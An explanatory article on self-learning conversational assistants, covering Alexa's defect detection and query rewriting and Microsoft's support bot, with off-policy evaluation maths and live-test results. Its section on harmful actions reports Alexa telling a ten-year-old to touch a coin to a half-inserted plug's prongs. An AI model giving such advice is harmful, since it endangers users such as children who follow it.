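# Handling defective actions in assistants that learn from their own use

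## How an assistant learns from its own logs, and what counts as a defective action

A conversational assistant is a program that acts on requests made in ordinary language, such as requests to play a song, set an alarm, answer a customer's question or write code. Traditionally, people read samples of its logged conversations and label what it should have done, and engineers train the next version on those labels. A self-learning assistant depends far less on this labelling. Its operator records each request, the assistant's action and the user's reaction, converts the reaction into a score, and retrains the assistant to favour actions that score well. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have all trained assistants on signals from their users.

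Learning from logs is appealing because of the problems with hand-labelling listed in Liu, Guo and colleagues' *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, an account of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Each domain, a broad class of requests such as music or shopping, typically needs tens of thousands of labelled utterances. Annotators often have to guess what a user meant ("the weather in Olympia" could refer to the American city or the Greek one), and privacy rules restrict which recordings they may use. Users, meanwhile, supply millions of reactions a day at no extra cost. But retraining doesn't always fix an error, and because it also affects behaviour that nobody complained about, it can break something that worked.

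A defective action is one that fails to fulfil the user's request or does harm. Evidence of a defect may come from the user's behaviour, a scoring model or a report.

### From spoken request to reply

Suppose a user says the assistant's name and then "play Fearless". In the design Amazon's researchers described in the early 2020s, a chain of separate models handles the request. A wake-word detector decides whether the user is addressing the device. Speech recognition turns the audio into text. Language understanding gives the text a domain (music) and an intent (play a song), and entity resolution matches "Fearless" to a particular track in a catalogue. Because the request may be ambiguous, this stage passes on a ranked set of interpretations. Skill routing then chooses one interpretation and one skill, Amazon's word for an application such as a music or weather service, as Kachuee, Nam and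 colleagues explain in *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (2022). The skill plays the track, and speech synthesis reads out a reply.

Khaziev, Shahid and colleagues (2022), in *FPI*, sorted the failures of a large commercial assistant into five types: the device wakes when nobody called it, speech recognition gets the words wrong, language understanding picks the wrong domain or intent, entity resolution picks the wrong item, or the final stage takes a wrong action although every earlier stage succeeded. In their example, speech recognition turned "open the garage door" into "open the garbage door", and the assistant told the user that no door of that name existed. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the failure happens at a later stage. The user says "Play Fearless" and the assistant plays a Pink Floyd track. The user stops it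 and repeats the request, the same track starts again, and the user finally asks for "Fearless by Taylor Swift".

Some errors are harmless, as when speech recognition drops "the" from the garage request and the door still opens. When several stages fail on the same request, Khaziev and colleagues count the first failure as the cause, which is hard even for people to identify. They measured this with F1, a score that combines how many errors an annotator catches with how many of the flagged cases are real. Against a more carefully checked set of labels, a single ordinary annotator averaged 57.4%, and only 33.8% on entity errors. The best model reached 53.5%. An earlier version of it improved from 33.1% to 40.3% when it could use the turns before and after the request, so the user's next move carries information about what went wrong.

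Older figures give a rough idea of where errors occurred. Sarikaya (2017), cited in *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants* (2017), attributed 24% of one assistant's errors to language understanding and 12%, the smallest share among six components, to speech recognition. Most errors therefore occurred after the assistant had recognized the words correctly.

### Turning reactions into a score

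Liu and colleagues describe Amazon's general framework for self-learning, which consists of collecting feedback, interpreting it, and learning from it. Feedback may be explicit, as when a user says "no, not that song" or answers the question "Did I play what you wanted?" Far more often it is implicit, such as interrupting, rephrasing, or letting the album play. Among defective turns on Alexa, about 93% of the feedback was implicit, 4.5% came in answer to a question from the assistant, and 2.5% consisted of remarks that users volunteered.

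The interpreter is a language model that reads a turn and up to two turns on either side, then predicts whether the turn was defective. Several mechanisms use its predictions. One proposes an alternative, such as a reworded request. Another blocks alternatives that users keep rejecting, and takes effect before any retraining. A third traces the defect to a component and produces training data for it. Retraining runs on a fixed schedule, such as weekly, or starts when enough new data has accumulated. The assistant can also ask the user, or Amazon can ask the skill's developer, what the right behaviour would have been.

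This approach depends on the interpreter, so Liu and colleagues checked it against human annotators on 20,000 turns. Alexa's request rewriting had cut defects by 19.8% according to the interpreter and by 17.1% according to the annotators' labels. These estimates are close enough for the interpreter to be useful, but its estimate was more favourable than the annotators' in six of the eight domains. The gaps were widest in general knowledge, video and shopping, where annotators had to search the web to work out what a user wanted.

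### What a log leaves out

The policy is the part of the assistant that assigns a probability to each available action in a given situation. In skill routing, an action pairs one interpretation with one skill, and the situation includes the transcript, the speech recogniser's confidence and the device type. The reward is a number that represents the user's satisfaction after the action. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one. Kachuee and colleagues built their reward from explicit and implicit feedback and the outputs of scoring models.

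They treated routing as a contextual bandit, a form of reinforcement learning in which each decision is a single step with its own reward. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) gives the standard definition. A situation is drawn together with a reward for each possible action. The policy receives only the situation and picks an action, and only that action's reward is then revealed. An advertiser, for example, learns whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement shown, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one.

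The main difference between learning from logs and learning from hand-made labels is that a log of a failed request records only that the chosen action failed, while a label gives the right answer. When the Pink Floyd track earns a reward of 0, the log doesn't show what reward the Taylor Swift track would have earned at that moment. Sometimes the user rephrases and the next turn supplies the missing information, but, as Kachuee and colleagues point out, a user may simply give up.

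The operator nonetheless has to train the next policy on these records. Off-policy learning means training a new policy on data recorded under a different one, called the logging policy. Off-policy evaluation uses the same records to estimate how well a new policy would perform before it goes live. The usual alternative is an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or the new policy. A/B tests give more reliable results, but they take time and expose users to the new policy even if it turns out to be bad.

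### Inverse propensity scoring

A log over-represents whatever the logging policy liked to do. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) corrects for this with a weight on each logged reward. The propensity is the probability with which a policy chose the logged action, and the weight is the new policy's probability of that action divided by the logging policy's. In the notation of Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, lightly adapted, the estimated average reward of the new policy is

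$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

where *N* is the number of logged requests, and *x*, *a* and *r* are the situation, action and reward of each. If the new policy would take an action three times as often as the old one did, each logged instance of it counts three times. The same expression can serve as a training objective: the learning algorithm adjusts the new policy's probabilities to make the estimate as high as possible.

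Four invented requests show the arithmetic.

| Request | Old probability | New probability | Reward | Weight | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last column adds up to 4.5, and dividing by four gives an estimate of 1.125. No policy can achieve that, since the highest possible reward is 1. The estimate is too high because of request 2. The logging policy rarely took that action, so its one appearance has a weight of 3. If that user had been dissatisfied, the estimate would have dropped to 0.375.

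An average weight far from 1 is a warning that the estimate may be unreliable. The expected weight under the logging policy is 1, because each action occurs with its old probability, and dividing by that probability cancels it, leaving the new probabilities, which sum to 1. Kachuee and colleagues therefore use the average weight as one of their checks before deployment. In the table it is 1.375. Dividing the 4.5 by the sum of the weights, 5.5, instead of by the number of requests lowers the estimate to about 0.82. This self-normalised estimate can never exceed the maximum reward, but it introduces a small bias. By another common check, the effective sample size, these four requests carry about as much information as 2.7 equally weighted ones.

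More data improves an IPS estimate, but slowly when the logging policy rarely chose the actions that the new policy prefers. Dudík and colleagues derive a formula for the variance of IPS in which one term grows with (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the logging policy chooses the new policy's preferred action. That factor is 0.25 when *p* is 0.8, 4 when *p* is 0.2, and 99 when *p* is 0.01.

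Douglas and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which a catalogue holds 10,000 items and the new policy would recommend only the ten best, each with equal probability. If the logging policy picks items uniformly at random, each record showing one of those ten gets a weight of 1,000. A log of 1,000 records will contain about one such record, so the estimate tends to be 0 or 1, depending on a single click. Logging that concentrated on ten likely favourites did as well with 1,000 records as uniform logging did with 100,000.

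One partial remedy is to cap the weights, which steadies the estimate but biases it. Another is the doubly robust method of Dudík and colleagues, which trains a separate model to predict the reward of every action and uses IPS only to correct that model's errors. It is unbiased if either the reward model or the recorded propensities are accurate. No reweighting can estimate the reward of an action that the logging policy never took. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) identifies two realistic situations where this happens, when the logging policy always takes its top choice and when an action is new. In both, existing methods cannot evaluate the missing action because the logs hold no reward for it. An assistant that learns from its logs must therefore sometimes take an action other than its top choice, and some users will get a worse answer as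 a result.

### Dislike, harm and regression

"Defect" covers three different troubles, and a reward based on satisfaction is good at catching only one of them.

In the plainest sense, a defective action is one that the user dislikes. Liu and colleagues use "defect" and "dissatisfaction" as synonyms, so the unwanted Pink Floyd track is defective because the user stopped it. Khaziev and colleagues instead ask whether the assistant delivered the response that its designers intended. When a user says "make me a sandwich" and the assistant replies that it does not know how, they count no error, although the user may be as annoyed as the one who got the wrong song.

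A regression is something that worked before an update and fails after it. Liu and colleagues give the example of the request "play dancing on my own tiesto remix". An improved language-understanding model correctly separates the song's title from the words "tiesto remix". But if the music service that receives this output was built to take the whole phrase as the title, the user gets the wrong music, or none, even though each component passes its own tests.

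An update can raise an assistant's average success rate while breaking a small group of requests. For example, if the success rate rises from 90% to 91% on 99% of requests but falls from 90% to zero on the other 1%, the overall rate still rises to 90.09%. In *Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems*, Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues (2023) warn that any update may improve the aggregate and break an edge case, and that frequent automatic updates create more opportunities for this to happen. They add that the incidents users report tend to occur in small segments of traffic where the reward is not very reliable.

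An action can also be defective because it is harmful, even though the user may not object to it. In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa, on her family's Echo speaker, for a challenge. Alexa told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a coin to the exposed prongs, which can cause an electric shock or a fire, according to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny*. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, heard this and shouted "No, Alexa, no!" She posted about it on 26 December with a screenshot of the device's activity log, according to Republic World's *Amazon fixes issue after Alexa 'challenges' 10-year-old to put coin in plug*. Amazon told the BBC that it had fixed the error as soon as it became aware of it, and had updated Alexa to prevent such recommendations.

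The suggestion came from the web. Alexa's reply began "Here's something I found on the web", according to Mediaite's *Amazon Hastily Reprograms Alexa After Device Tries to Electrocute 10-Year-Old Girl*, and the "penny challenge" had been circulating on TikTok and other sites for about a year. Amazon's statement did not name the component that selected the passage. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a learned routing policy was involved, so it would be a mistake to classify the case as a failure of self-learning.

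The incident is still a fair test of satisfaction as a measure. The girl asked for a challenge and got one, so if she had been alone and pleased with it, her behaviour would have looked like success. The mother's shout might have registered as an interruption, but on a scale from 0 to 1, interruptions over a live socket and over the wrong song both score 0. Text chatbots have a related problem. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a case in which a user responded positively after getting a model to produce material that its safety training should have blocked. The paper also reports mixed results from using feedback in real conversations to improve a model. Operators who want to catch harm need another source of evidence, such as reports from the public or a model that scores safety separately.

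### The cost of changing and of standing still

A policy that never changes keeps its existing errors and acquires new ones as developers add, alter and withdraw skills. A new hit called "Fearless" can also make a previously correct answer wrong. But changing the policy freely causes errors too. Kachuee and colleagues describe two ways this happens when a new policy simply maximizes average reward. It may get worse in little-used domains while the average improves. It may also try alternatives too aggressively, and because it learns from logs only at the next retraining, users keep getting the bad choices until then.

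Most practical methods fall between these extremes. An operator can set a minimum replication rate, which is how often a new policy makes the same choice as the current one, or can handle a known problem case with a hand-written rule, called a hot-fix, instead of the learned policy. But a high replication rate preserves bad choices along with good ones, and hot-fixes bring back the manual work that self-learning was supposed to remove.

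### Alexa since 2025

Amazon has since rebuilt the assistant as Alexa+, which it introduced in February 2025. Alexa+ matches each request to one of several large language models, including Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. The models can call outside services directly, several in a row if necessary, so a request to book lunch and tell a friend leads to a reservation and then a text message. Groups of systems, services and instructions, which Amazon calls "experts", carry out the tasks. According to All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), developers are moving away from mapping phrases to intents, and instead expose a service through a programming interface and let the language models interpret the request.

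The contextual bandit fits a chain of calls poorly, because one score for the whole exchange does not show which step was defective. For example, an assistant might make a reservation correctly but send a message to the wrong friend.

The public accounts of learning are more general. Amazon says that Alexa+ picks up preferences implicitly, by matching common patterns, and explicitly, by asking for confirmation or storing facts that users tell it to remember. This personalisation need not involve retraining a shared policy. Daniel Rausch, the vice-president in charge of Alexa, said in an interview for *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era* that more than 70 models are behind the assistant. He mentioned reinforcement learning among the methods used to shape them, and said that customers can control whether their data is used for training. He did not explain what the reward is or how Amazon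 compares a new version with the old one.

Alexa+ is still changing. Amazon opened it to all US users after nearly a year of early access, which the company used to gather feedback and add safeguards, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout*. Tate's *Amazon is reportedly working on a more powerful agentic Alexa assistant* (July 2026) describes a project, code-named Moonraker, to handle multi-step tasks better. Early access in Japan began on 29 October 2026, according to *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026) on the Japanese news site ケータイ Watch. The detailed research on Alexa's self-learning, from 2019 to 2023, covers the earlier chain of separate models.

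## Microsoft's support agent: rules the learned policy may not break

The Microsoft Virtual Agent was a chatbot that gave first-line support for products such as Windows, Office, Xbox and Skype. Customers reached it through Microsoft's support website or the Get Help app in Windows 10, and in 2021 millions of them used it every day. Its engineers treated choosing its actions as a contextual bandit problem, as Amazon's did with skill routing, so it too had to try actions other than the one it rated highest. But some experiments were not allowed. For example, a customer who asked for a human had to get one, whatever the policy would otherwise have tried.

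*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) explains how the team rebuilt the agent around such rules. *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports live tests of the policies that followed.

### Two decisions and three signals

Microsoft applied learning to two of the agent's decisions. One was how to respond to a typed query, such as "i lost my email". Search components retrieved a short list of candidates, each a support article or a scripted troubleshooting dialogue. The policy could open one candidate directly, confirm one with a yes/no question, or offer two to four in a multiple-choice question that included "None of the above". It could also use none of them and ask the customer to name the product and describe the issue.

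The policy made its other decision before the customer had typed anything. When someone clicked "Get help" on a Windows settings page, such as Bluetooth or Printers, the policy recommended up to six of about 3,000 solutions, or fell back on six that editors had chosen. Windows had about 200 of these pages, too many for the editors to cover individually, and most showed the same six topics.

Customers' reactions supplied three signals. Clicks showed which suggestion a customer picked, but there was no click when the policy opened a solution directly. After a final answer, the agent asked, "Did this solve your problem?", and the reply to this survey question served as the main reward. Customers could also escalate by asking for a human agent. Escalations cost Microsoft money, so the team monitored them but at first did not train on them.

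A long conversation could take place between the policy's choice and the survey. The engineers still attributed the survey answer to that choice alone, so a correct choice could look like a defective action if the troubleshooting script that followed was bad.

### Separating binding rules from old assumptions

In the agent's original design, hand-configured rules took precedence over the learned component. They shortened its list of candidates, bypassed it, or replaced its choice afterwards. Karampatziakis and colleagues concluded that most of these rules were just assumptions developers had made when they had little data. One rule favoured multi-step dialogues over support articles. That is reasonable in general, but an uncommon fault may have a good article and no dialogue.

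The team kept a small number of assumptions as binding "business rules". The rest could serve as the starting policy, which later training could overturn. In the new design, the search components retrieve candidate actions, the business rules remove any that are forbidden, and the policy assigns probabilities to those that remain. The system then draws one action and logs it with its probability. Every request passes through the policy, so none is missing from the log.

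A binding rule gives a forbidden action a probability of zero from the start. With a penalty in the reward, the policy must break the rule some number of times before training discourages it, and it may keep doing so if that earns enough reward elsewhere. A binding rule also protects customers where the survey would mislead, since someone who asked for a human and got an article instead might still solve the problem and answer "yes". But the rule covers only cases that somebody foresaw, and the software still has to recognise that a customer is asking for a person.

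### How overriding a choice corrupts the log

An operator could instead let the policy choose freely and replace any forbidden choice afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes both arrangements, a "preemptive" shield that acts before the choice and a "post-posed" one that acts after it. Either can keep a forbidden action from reaching the customer. But if the assistant learns from its logs, overriding a choice afterwards causes a problem with the recorded probabilities.

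Suppose the policy shows an article with probability 0.9 and a dialogue with probability 0.1, and a later rule replaces half of the articles with the dialogue. Customers then see the dialogue 55% of the time. If the log records the dialogue with the policy's probability of 0.1, inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gives each instance a weight of 10 when it evaluates a new policy that always shows the dialogue. The correct weight is 1/0.55, or about 1.8, so the estimated reward is 5.5 times too high.

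Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) measured the damage on real data in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*. They had built the Decision Service, the Microsoft system on which the support agent's learning was based, and used it to choose news stories for the MSN homepage. MSN's editors sometimes locked a story in place, and a typical system would log only the editors' choice. To simulate this error, the researchers overrode 10% of the actions in their training data. The policy's estimated performance then differed by a factor of three between the training data and the test data. With correct data, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other.

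They remedied this by logging the policy's own choice and its probability at the moment of decision. This makes the probabilities right, and the estimate then describes the policy and the overrides together. In the invented example, however, half of the rewards logged for the article would come from the dialogue, so the log would still be a poor guide to the article. Applying the rules before the policy chooses avoids both problems.

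There is some evidence that the order also affects what a policy learns. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared the two arrangements on simulated control problems, including cruise control and an oil pump. Agents that trained with unsafe actions already removed did better than agents whose choices a shield corrected only after training. The second group could learn a strategy that relied on forbidden actions, and the corrections then disrupted it.

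### Effective sample size

Even with accurate probabilities, a log may hold very little information about a new policy. Effective sample size measures this by estimating how many equally weighted records would be as informative as the weighted ones:

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here *w* is the IPS weight of each logged request. The effective sample size equals the number of requests if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the others.

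Karampatziakis and colleagues used it to explain why they gave up ε-greedy exploration, in which the policy usually takes its preferred action but sometimes picks one at random. In their example, there are 20 actions and the policy explores 10% of the time. It takes the preferred action with probability 0.9 + 0.1/20 = 0.905, because a random pick can also land on that action, and each of the other 19 with probability 0.005.

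Now suppose a new policy picks the old policy's preferred action on half of all requests and one particular other action on the rest. In a log of 10,000 requests, about 4,525 of the 5,000 records where the policies agree show the preferred action, and each gets a weight of 1/0.905, or about 1.1. Of the 5,000 records where the policies differ, only about 25 show the new policy's action, and each gets a weight of 200. All other records get a weight of zero.

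The mean squared weight is therefore

$$0.5 \times \frac{1}{0.905} + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{0.005} \approx 100.55$$

The mean weight is 1, so the effective share of the data is 1/100.55, or about 1%. The 10,000 requests are therefore about as informative as 100 equally weighted ones. Half of the total weight belongs to 25 customers, and if one of them had answered "no" instead of "yes", the estimated success rate would fall by two percentage points.

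The paper says the new policy acts "randomly" when it disagrees, but its 1% figure fits a policy that picks a single alternative. If the new policy spread those choices evenly over the other 19 actions, the effective share would be about 17%.

Effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it can look adequate even when the log has no data on some of the new policy's choices. If the logging policy never explored and a new policy agreed with it half the time, the weights would be 1 on half of the records and 0 on the rest. The effective share would be 50%, although the log would contain nothing about the new policy's other choices. The average weight would show the gap, because it would be 0.5 instead of 1, so both figures are worth checking.

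### Exploring plausible actions and staying close to the old policy

One way to raise the effective sample size is to explore only among plausible actions. This was difficult at first because the agent's existing policy returned a single best action, and its search components scored candidates on incompatible scales. The engineers settled for a simple ranking with the existing policy's choice at the top. They set a weight for each rank by hand, then divided each weight by the total to get probabilities.

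With three candidates and invented weights of 18, 1 and 1, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. A new policy that agrees half the time and otherwise picks the second candidate has an effective share of about 9.5%, compared with 1% in the earlier example. Customers still see the first choice almost as often as in that example. On Microsoft's production data, ranked exploration gave much more reliable estimates than ε-greedy. The researchers advised replacing ranked exploration with the model's own scores once a learned model became the default policy.

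Exploration also made the agent unpredictable, since a customer who repeated a question might get a different answer. The engineers therefore derived the random draw from the customer's identifier and the query, so that the same customer got the same answer to the same question. In an earlier version, the identifier was suddenly empty for a large fraction of the data, and the offline estimates stopped matching the live results. The team then added statistical tests to detect such failures.

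The other way to raise the effective sample size is to train the new policy to stay near the old one. Regularization towards the logging policy subtracts a penalty from the training objective:

$$\hat{V}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \lambda D(\pi_{\text{new}}, \pi_{\text{old}})$$

The first term is the estimated reward, *D* measures how far the two policies' probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Karampatziakis and colleagues found that the penalty could increase the effective sample size fivefold without much effect on the average reward, which narrowed confidence intervals to about 45% of their previous width. Several choices of *D* worked about equally well.

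The penalty makes a policy easier to evaluate, but it has the same drawback as a high replication rate. Amazon's engineers later handled this trade-off in Alexa by setting explicit targets for the replication rate.

Researchers who train large language models still disagree about the penalty. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers from older versions of the same model. They found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicted a collapse in training. Their method takes smaller training steps when the effective sample size falls. It leaves out an explicit penalty for moving away from the older model because the penalty held back learning in their experiments.

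*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) keeps the penalty but sets its strength from the effective sample size, so that it disappears when all the weights are equal. In one test, the model generated answers at lower numerical precision than it used in training, which made the weights uneven. After 30 iterations, a model trained with GRPO, a common method with a fixed limit on the weights, scored below the untrained model on all five mathematics benchmarks, while the model trained with the adjustable penalty stayed above it. This favours an adjustable penalty over a fixed limit, at least in mathematics, where a program can check the answers and the reward is far less noisy than one based on a customer survey.

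### Filling in missing survey answers

Most of the support agent's customers ignored the survey, so most logged actions had no main reward. Karampatziakis and colleagues filled the gaps with reward imputation, training a separate model on the conversations with survey answers to predict the answers in the rest. The model's inputs included whether the policy had opened a solution directly and whether the customer had clicked "None of the above". The researchers warned against using escalation as an input. Escalation would predict the answer well, but they regarded it as a consequence of a bad experience and therefore causally dubious.

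Policies trained on the imputed rewards did better on held-out data than policies trained directly on the reward used for evaluation. But the researchers did not know whether the customers who did not answer resembled those who did. If dissatisfied customers were more likely to leave without answering, the model would have learned from an unusually satisfied group and predicted too many successes.

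### Changing the rules and closing the loop

Business rules change along with products and support articles, and a change can expose customers to actions the policy has never tried. The engineers kept the rules in a separate component that they could run on old logs, and they logged forbidden candidate actions as well as permitted ones. They could then use off-policy evaluation to estimate the effect of a proposed rule that removed actions. If a rule added actions, the log held no rewards for them, but the engineers could still find the requests where the new actions would appear, calculate how likely the current policy was to choose them, and ask people to judge the risk.

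A model may score a new action highly without any evidence about it. Karampatziakis and colleagues suggested marking each model with the version of the rules in force when it was trained. The live system could then identify newly permitted actions and cap their probability at a low value. Some customers would still receive these actions, providing data for the next model, which could choose them without the cap.

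The researchers were similarly cautious about letting the agent retrain itself, and recommended two A/B tests. The first should test a single fixed model, to catch any mismatch between offline estimates and live results. The second should test the whole self-updating loop, because the model may change greatly with each update even if the first version was good. During the second test, the loop should train only on its own share of the traffic. Otherwise it would benefit from data it would not have once it served everyone.

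### Results of the live tests

By 2021 the team had a guard-rail for the policies that clarified queries, meaning a condition that a new policy had to meet before deployment. The team tried a candidate on customers only if its estimated reward offline was higher than the logging policy's, with low variance. They then used an A/B test to decide whether to make it the default.

The main measure was the problem resolution rate, the share of sessions with a positive survey answer among all sessions with any answer. Sajeev and colleagues reported relative changes, so an increase of 12.45%, for example, would raise a rate of 40% to about 45%.

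| Policy tested | Compared with | Problem resolution | Escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-linear bandit for clarifying queries | Deep network trained by policy gradient | +12.45% | −1.12% (p = 0.06) |
| Same method, also trained to reduce escalations | Policy then in production | +4.66% | −2.29% |
| Same method, retrained hourly | Fixed version | +1.48% | −0.5% (p = 0.44) |
| Thompson sampling for recommendations, launch test | Policy then in production | +1.13% (p = 0.24) | −1.73% (p = 0.37) |
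| Same policy, monitored for several weeks | Editors' fixed lists | +2.36% | −4.09% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two policies were equally good. The table gives p-values above 0.05.

The paper's two headline results, a gain of over 12% in problem resolution and a fall of over 4% in escalations, came from different methods doing different jobs. The first belongs to the neural-linear bandit. In this method, a neural network learns to predict the reward from the query, the candidate and the customer's context. Engineers then remove its last layer and fit a linear model to the 2,048 numbers that the rest of the network produces. The linear model predicts the reward of each candidate and indicates how much evidence supports the prediction. The policy chooses a candidate with probability proportional to

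$$e^{-2\,b\,g^2}$$

where *g* is the gap between its predicted reward and the best one, and *b* is roughly the number of times that the policy has tried it in similar situations. A candidate gets more trials if it looks nearly as good as the favourite or if there is little evidence about it. The formula also supplies the probability that the log needs.

The bandit and the older network had the same inputs, so better information about the customer cannot explain the gain. The bandit also resolved more problems than the agent's original hand-written rules, but it led to more escalations. Sajeev and colleagues thought this was because the bandit more often showed no candidate when none fitted, which sent customers to a human. That may also have raised its measured resolution rate, since a customer who never receives an answer has nothing to mark as unhelpful.

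The fall in escalations came from Thompson sampling, which chose the recommendations on the settings pages. For each page and solution, the method uses past successes and failures to estimate a range of plausible success rates. It draws a random value from each range and ranks the solutions by their draws. A solution with few trials has a wide range, so it sometimes ranks high and gets another chance. As a precaution, the system compared each sampled list's total score with that of the editors' list and showed the list with the higher score.

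The first version of this policy caused the clearest regression in Microsoft's account. It multiplied the estimated chance of a click by the estimated chance of a "yes" in the survey. In its A/B test, more customers engaged with the agent and more sessions ended in presumed success, so the team deployed it to everyone except a small share of traffic, which stayed on the editors' old lists. Over time, the new policy's problem resolution rate fell behind that of the old lists. The policy was updating itself automatically, so the A/B test could not have shown how later versions would behave.

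For pages with enough survey answers, the second version gave less weight to clicks. Its launch test showed no reliable change in problem resolution or escalations, but both improved during the weeks of monitoring. Hourly retraining of the query-clarifying policy had a shorter trial of two weeks, so its small gain is weaker evidence that the loop would stay stable.

The resolution figures come only from the minority of customers who answered the survey. In the test with the 12.45% gain, Microsoft calculated the resolution rate from 94,000 sessions and the escalation rate from 473,000. It also counted each session separately, so a customer who answered "yes" and came back the next day with the same fault still counted as a success.

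### What followed

Microsoft also turned the Decision Service into a product, Azure Personalizer, after a successful pilot, according to Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning*. This cloud service let other companies train contextual bandits on their own users' reactions. Microsoft stopped allowing customers to set up new instances on 20 September 2023 and set 1 October 2026 as the retirement date, according to its *Personalizer documentation*. By 2024, Microsoft's own support organisation, which handled more than 145 million interactions a year, was introducing Copilot, the company's generative AI assistant, to help human agents write replies and find information. It also planned to resolve many cases through AI chatbots and other self-help tools (Microsoft, 2024).

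## Alexa's query rewriting: finding errors from what users do next

Microsoft's support agent had to try alternatives because its logs held rewards only for the actions it had taken. Users of a voice assistant often supply the alternative themselves. When Alexa fails to play a song, many users ask again in different words, and the request that works shows what the first one should have produced. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2020) explains how Amazon uses these rephrased requests to correct errors, in a system that was in service by 2019.

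Alexa's query rewriter sits between speech recognition and language understanding, and replaces requests that tend to fail with ones that worked for other users. If speech recognition produces "play babe shark", the rewriter changes it to "play baby shark". It also replaces phrasings that Alexa cannot interpret, so "don't ever play that song again" becomes "thumbs down this song". It can correct users' own mistakes too, such as the wrong frequency for a radio station. Alexa makes the change without asking, because Amazon's researchers thought a confirmation question would itself annoy users.

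The rewriter learns from feedback by counting what users did on their own and passing one user's successful wording on to others. This is collaborative filtering, which is also used for shopping recommendations. It is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, where a policy tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Amazon later trained skill routing that way, with satisfaction as the reward. For the rewriter, a daily job uses three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers to build a table of requests and their replacements, without retraining the language-understanding models. Alexa checks the table as each request arrives.

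### Labelling success and failure

The job first splits the logs into sessions, in which consecutive requests are at most 45 seconds apart. It then labels the end of each session as a success or a failure.

A session counts as a failure if it ends with an interruption or if the user gives up after an error message. All other sessions count as successes. In one interrupted session, a user says "play a lever", Alexa starts "Lever" by The Mavis's, and the user says "stop" and nothing more. In an abandoned one, Alexa reports that it cannot find "maj and dragons" and the user gives up. Ponnusamy and colleagues call "stop" explicit feedback, while Liu and colleagues class interruptions as implicit, but the session is labeled a failure either way.

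A rephrased request gets neither label. It links the first wording to the second, and the outcome of the second wording determines whether the link is useful. If the user says "stop" before rephrasing, the job deletes the "stop" and keeps the link.

Treating every other ending as a success is crude, because a user who gets the wrong song and lets it play looks satisfied. Some users also respond to a failure by asking for something else, such as "play pop music", which creates a misleading link between the two requests. The system relies on having enough users to outweigh such cases, since people who want the same song tend to make the same correction.

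The job pools evidence from different wordings by replacing each one with Alexa's interpretation of it, which consists of the domain, the intent and any names. "Play 'Despicable Me'" and "Put on 'Despicable Me'" then count as the same request, according to Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects*. This still leaves about a million different interpretations.

### The absorbing Markov chain

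A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the others. It is absorbing if every path eventually reaches a state that it cannot leave. Here the ordinary states are requests, and the two absorbing states are success and failure.

Take a small example with invented figures:

| Request | Succeeds | Fails | User says "play imagine dragons" next |
|---|---|---|---|
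| "play maj and dragons" | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| "play imagine dragons" | 90% | 10% | – |

The system scores each possible replacement by multiplying the chance that users reach it by the chance that it then succeeds. For "play imagine dragons", the score is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The original request scores 0.10, its success rate. Since 0.36 is higher, Alexa uses the rewrite.

Real users may take several steps or repeat themselves, so the general formula adds up all the routes from the original request *s* to a candidate *t*:

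$$\text{score}(s \to t) = N_{s,t}\; P(\text{success} \mid t), \qquad N = I + Q + Q^2 + \dots = (I - Q)^{-1}$$

*Q* is the table of probabilities of moving from one request to another in one step, *Q*² gives the probabilities for two steps, and so on. The identity matrix *I* stands for zero steps.

In the researchers' illustration, Alexa mishears the album title "Despicable Me" as "stickable me". Half of users then reach the right album by one of two routes, a quarter repeat the same request, and a quarter give up. Those who repeat the request face the same odds again, which adds another eighth of users, then a thirty-second, and so on. In total, 2/3 of users eventually reach the album, even though the misheard request never succeeds by itself.

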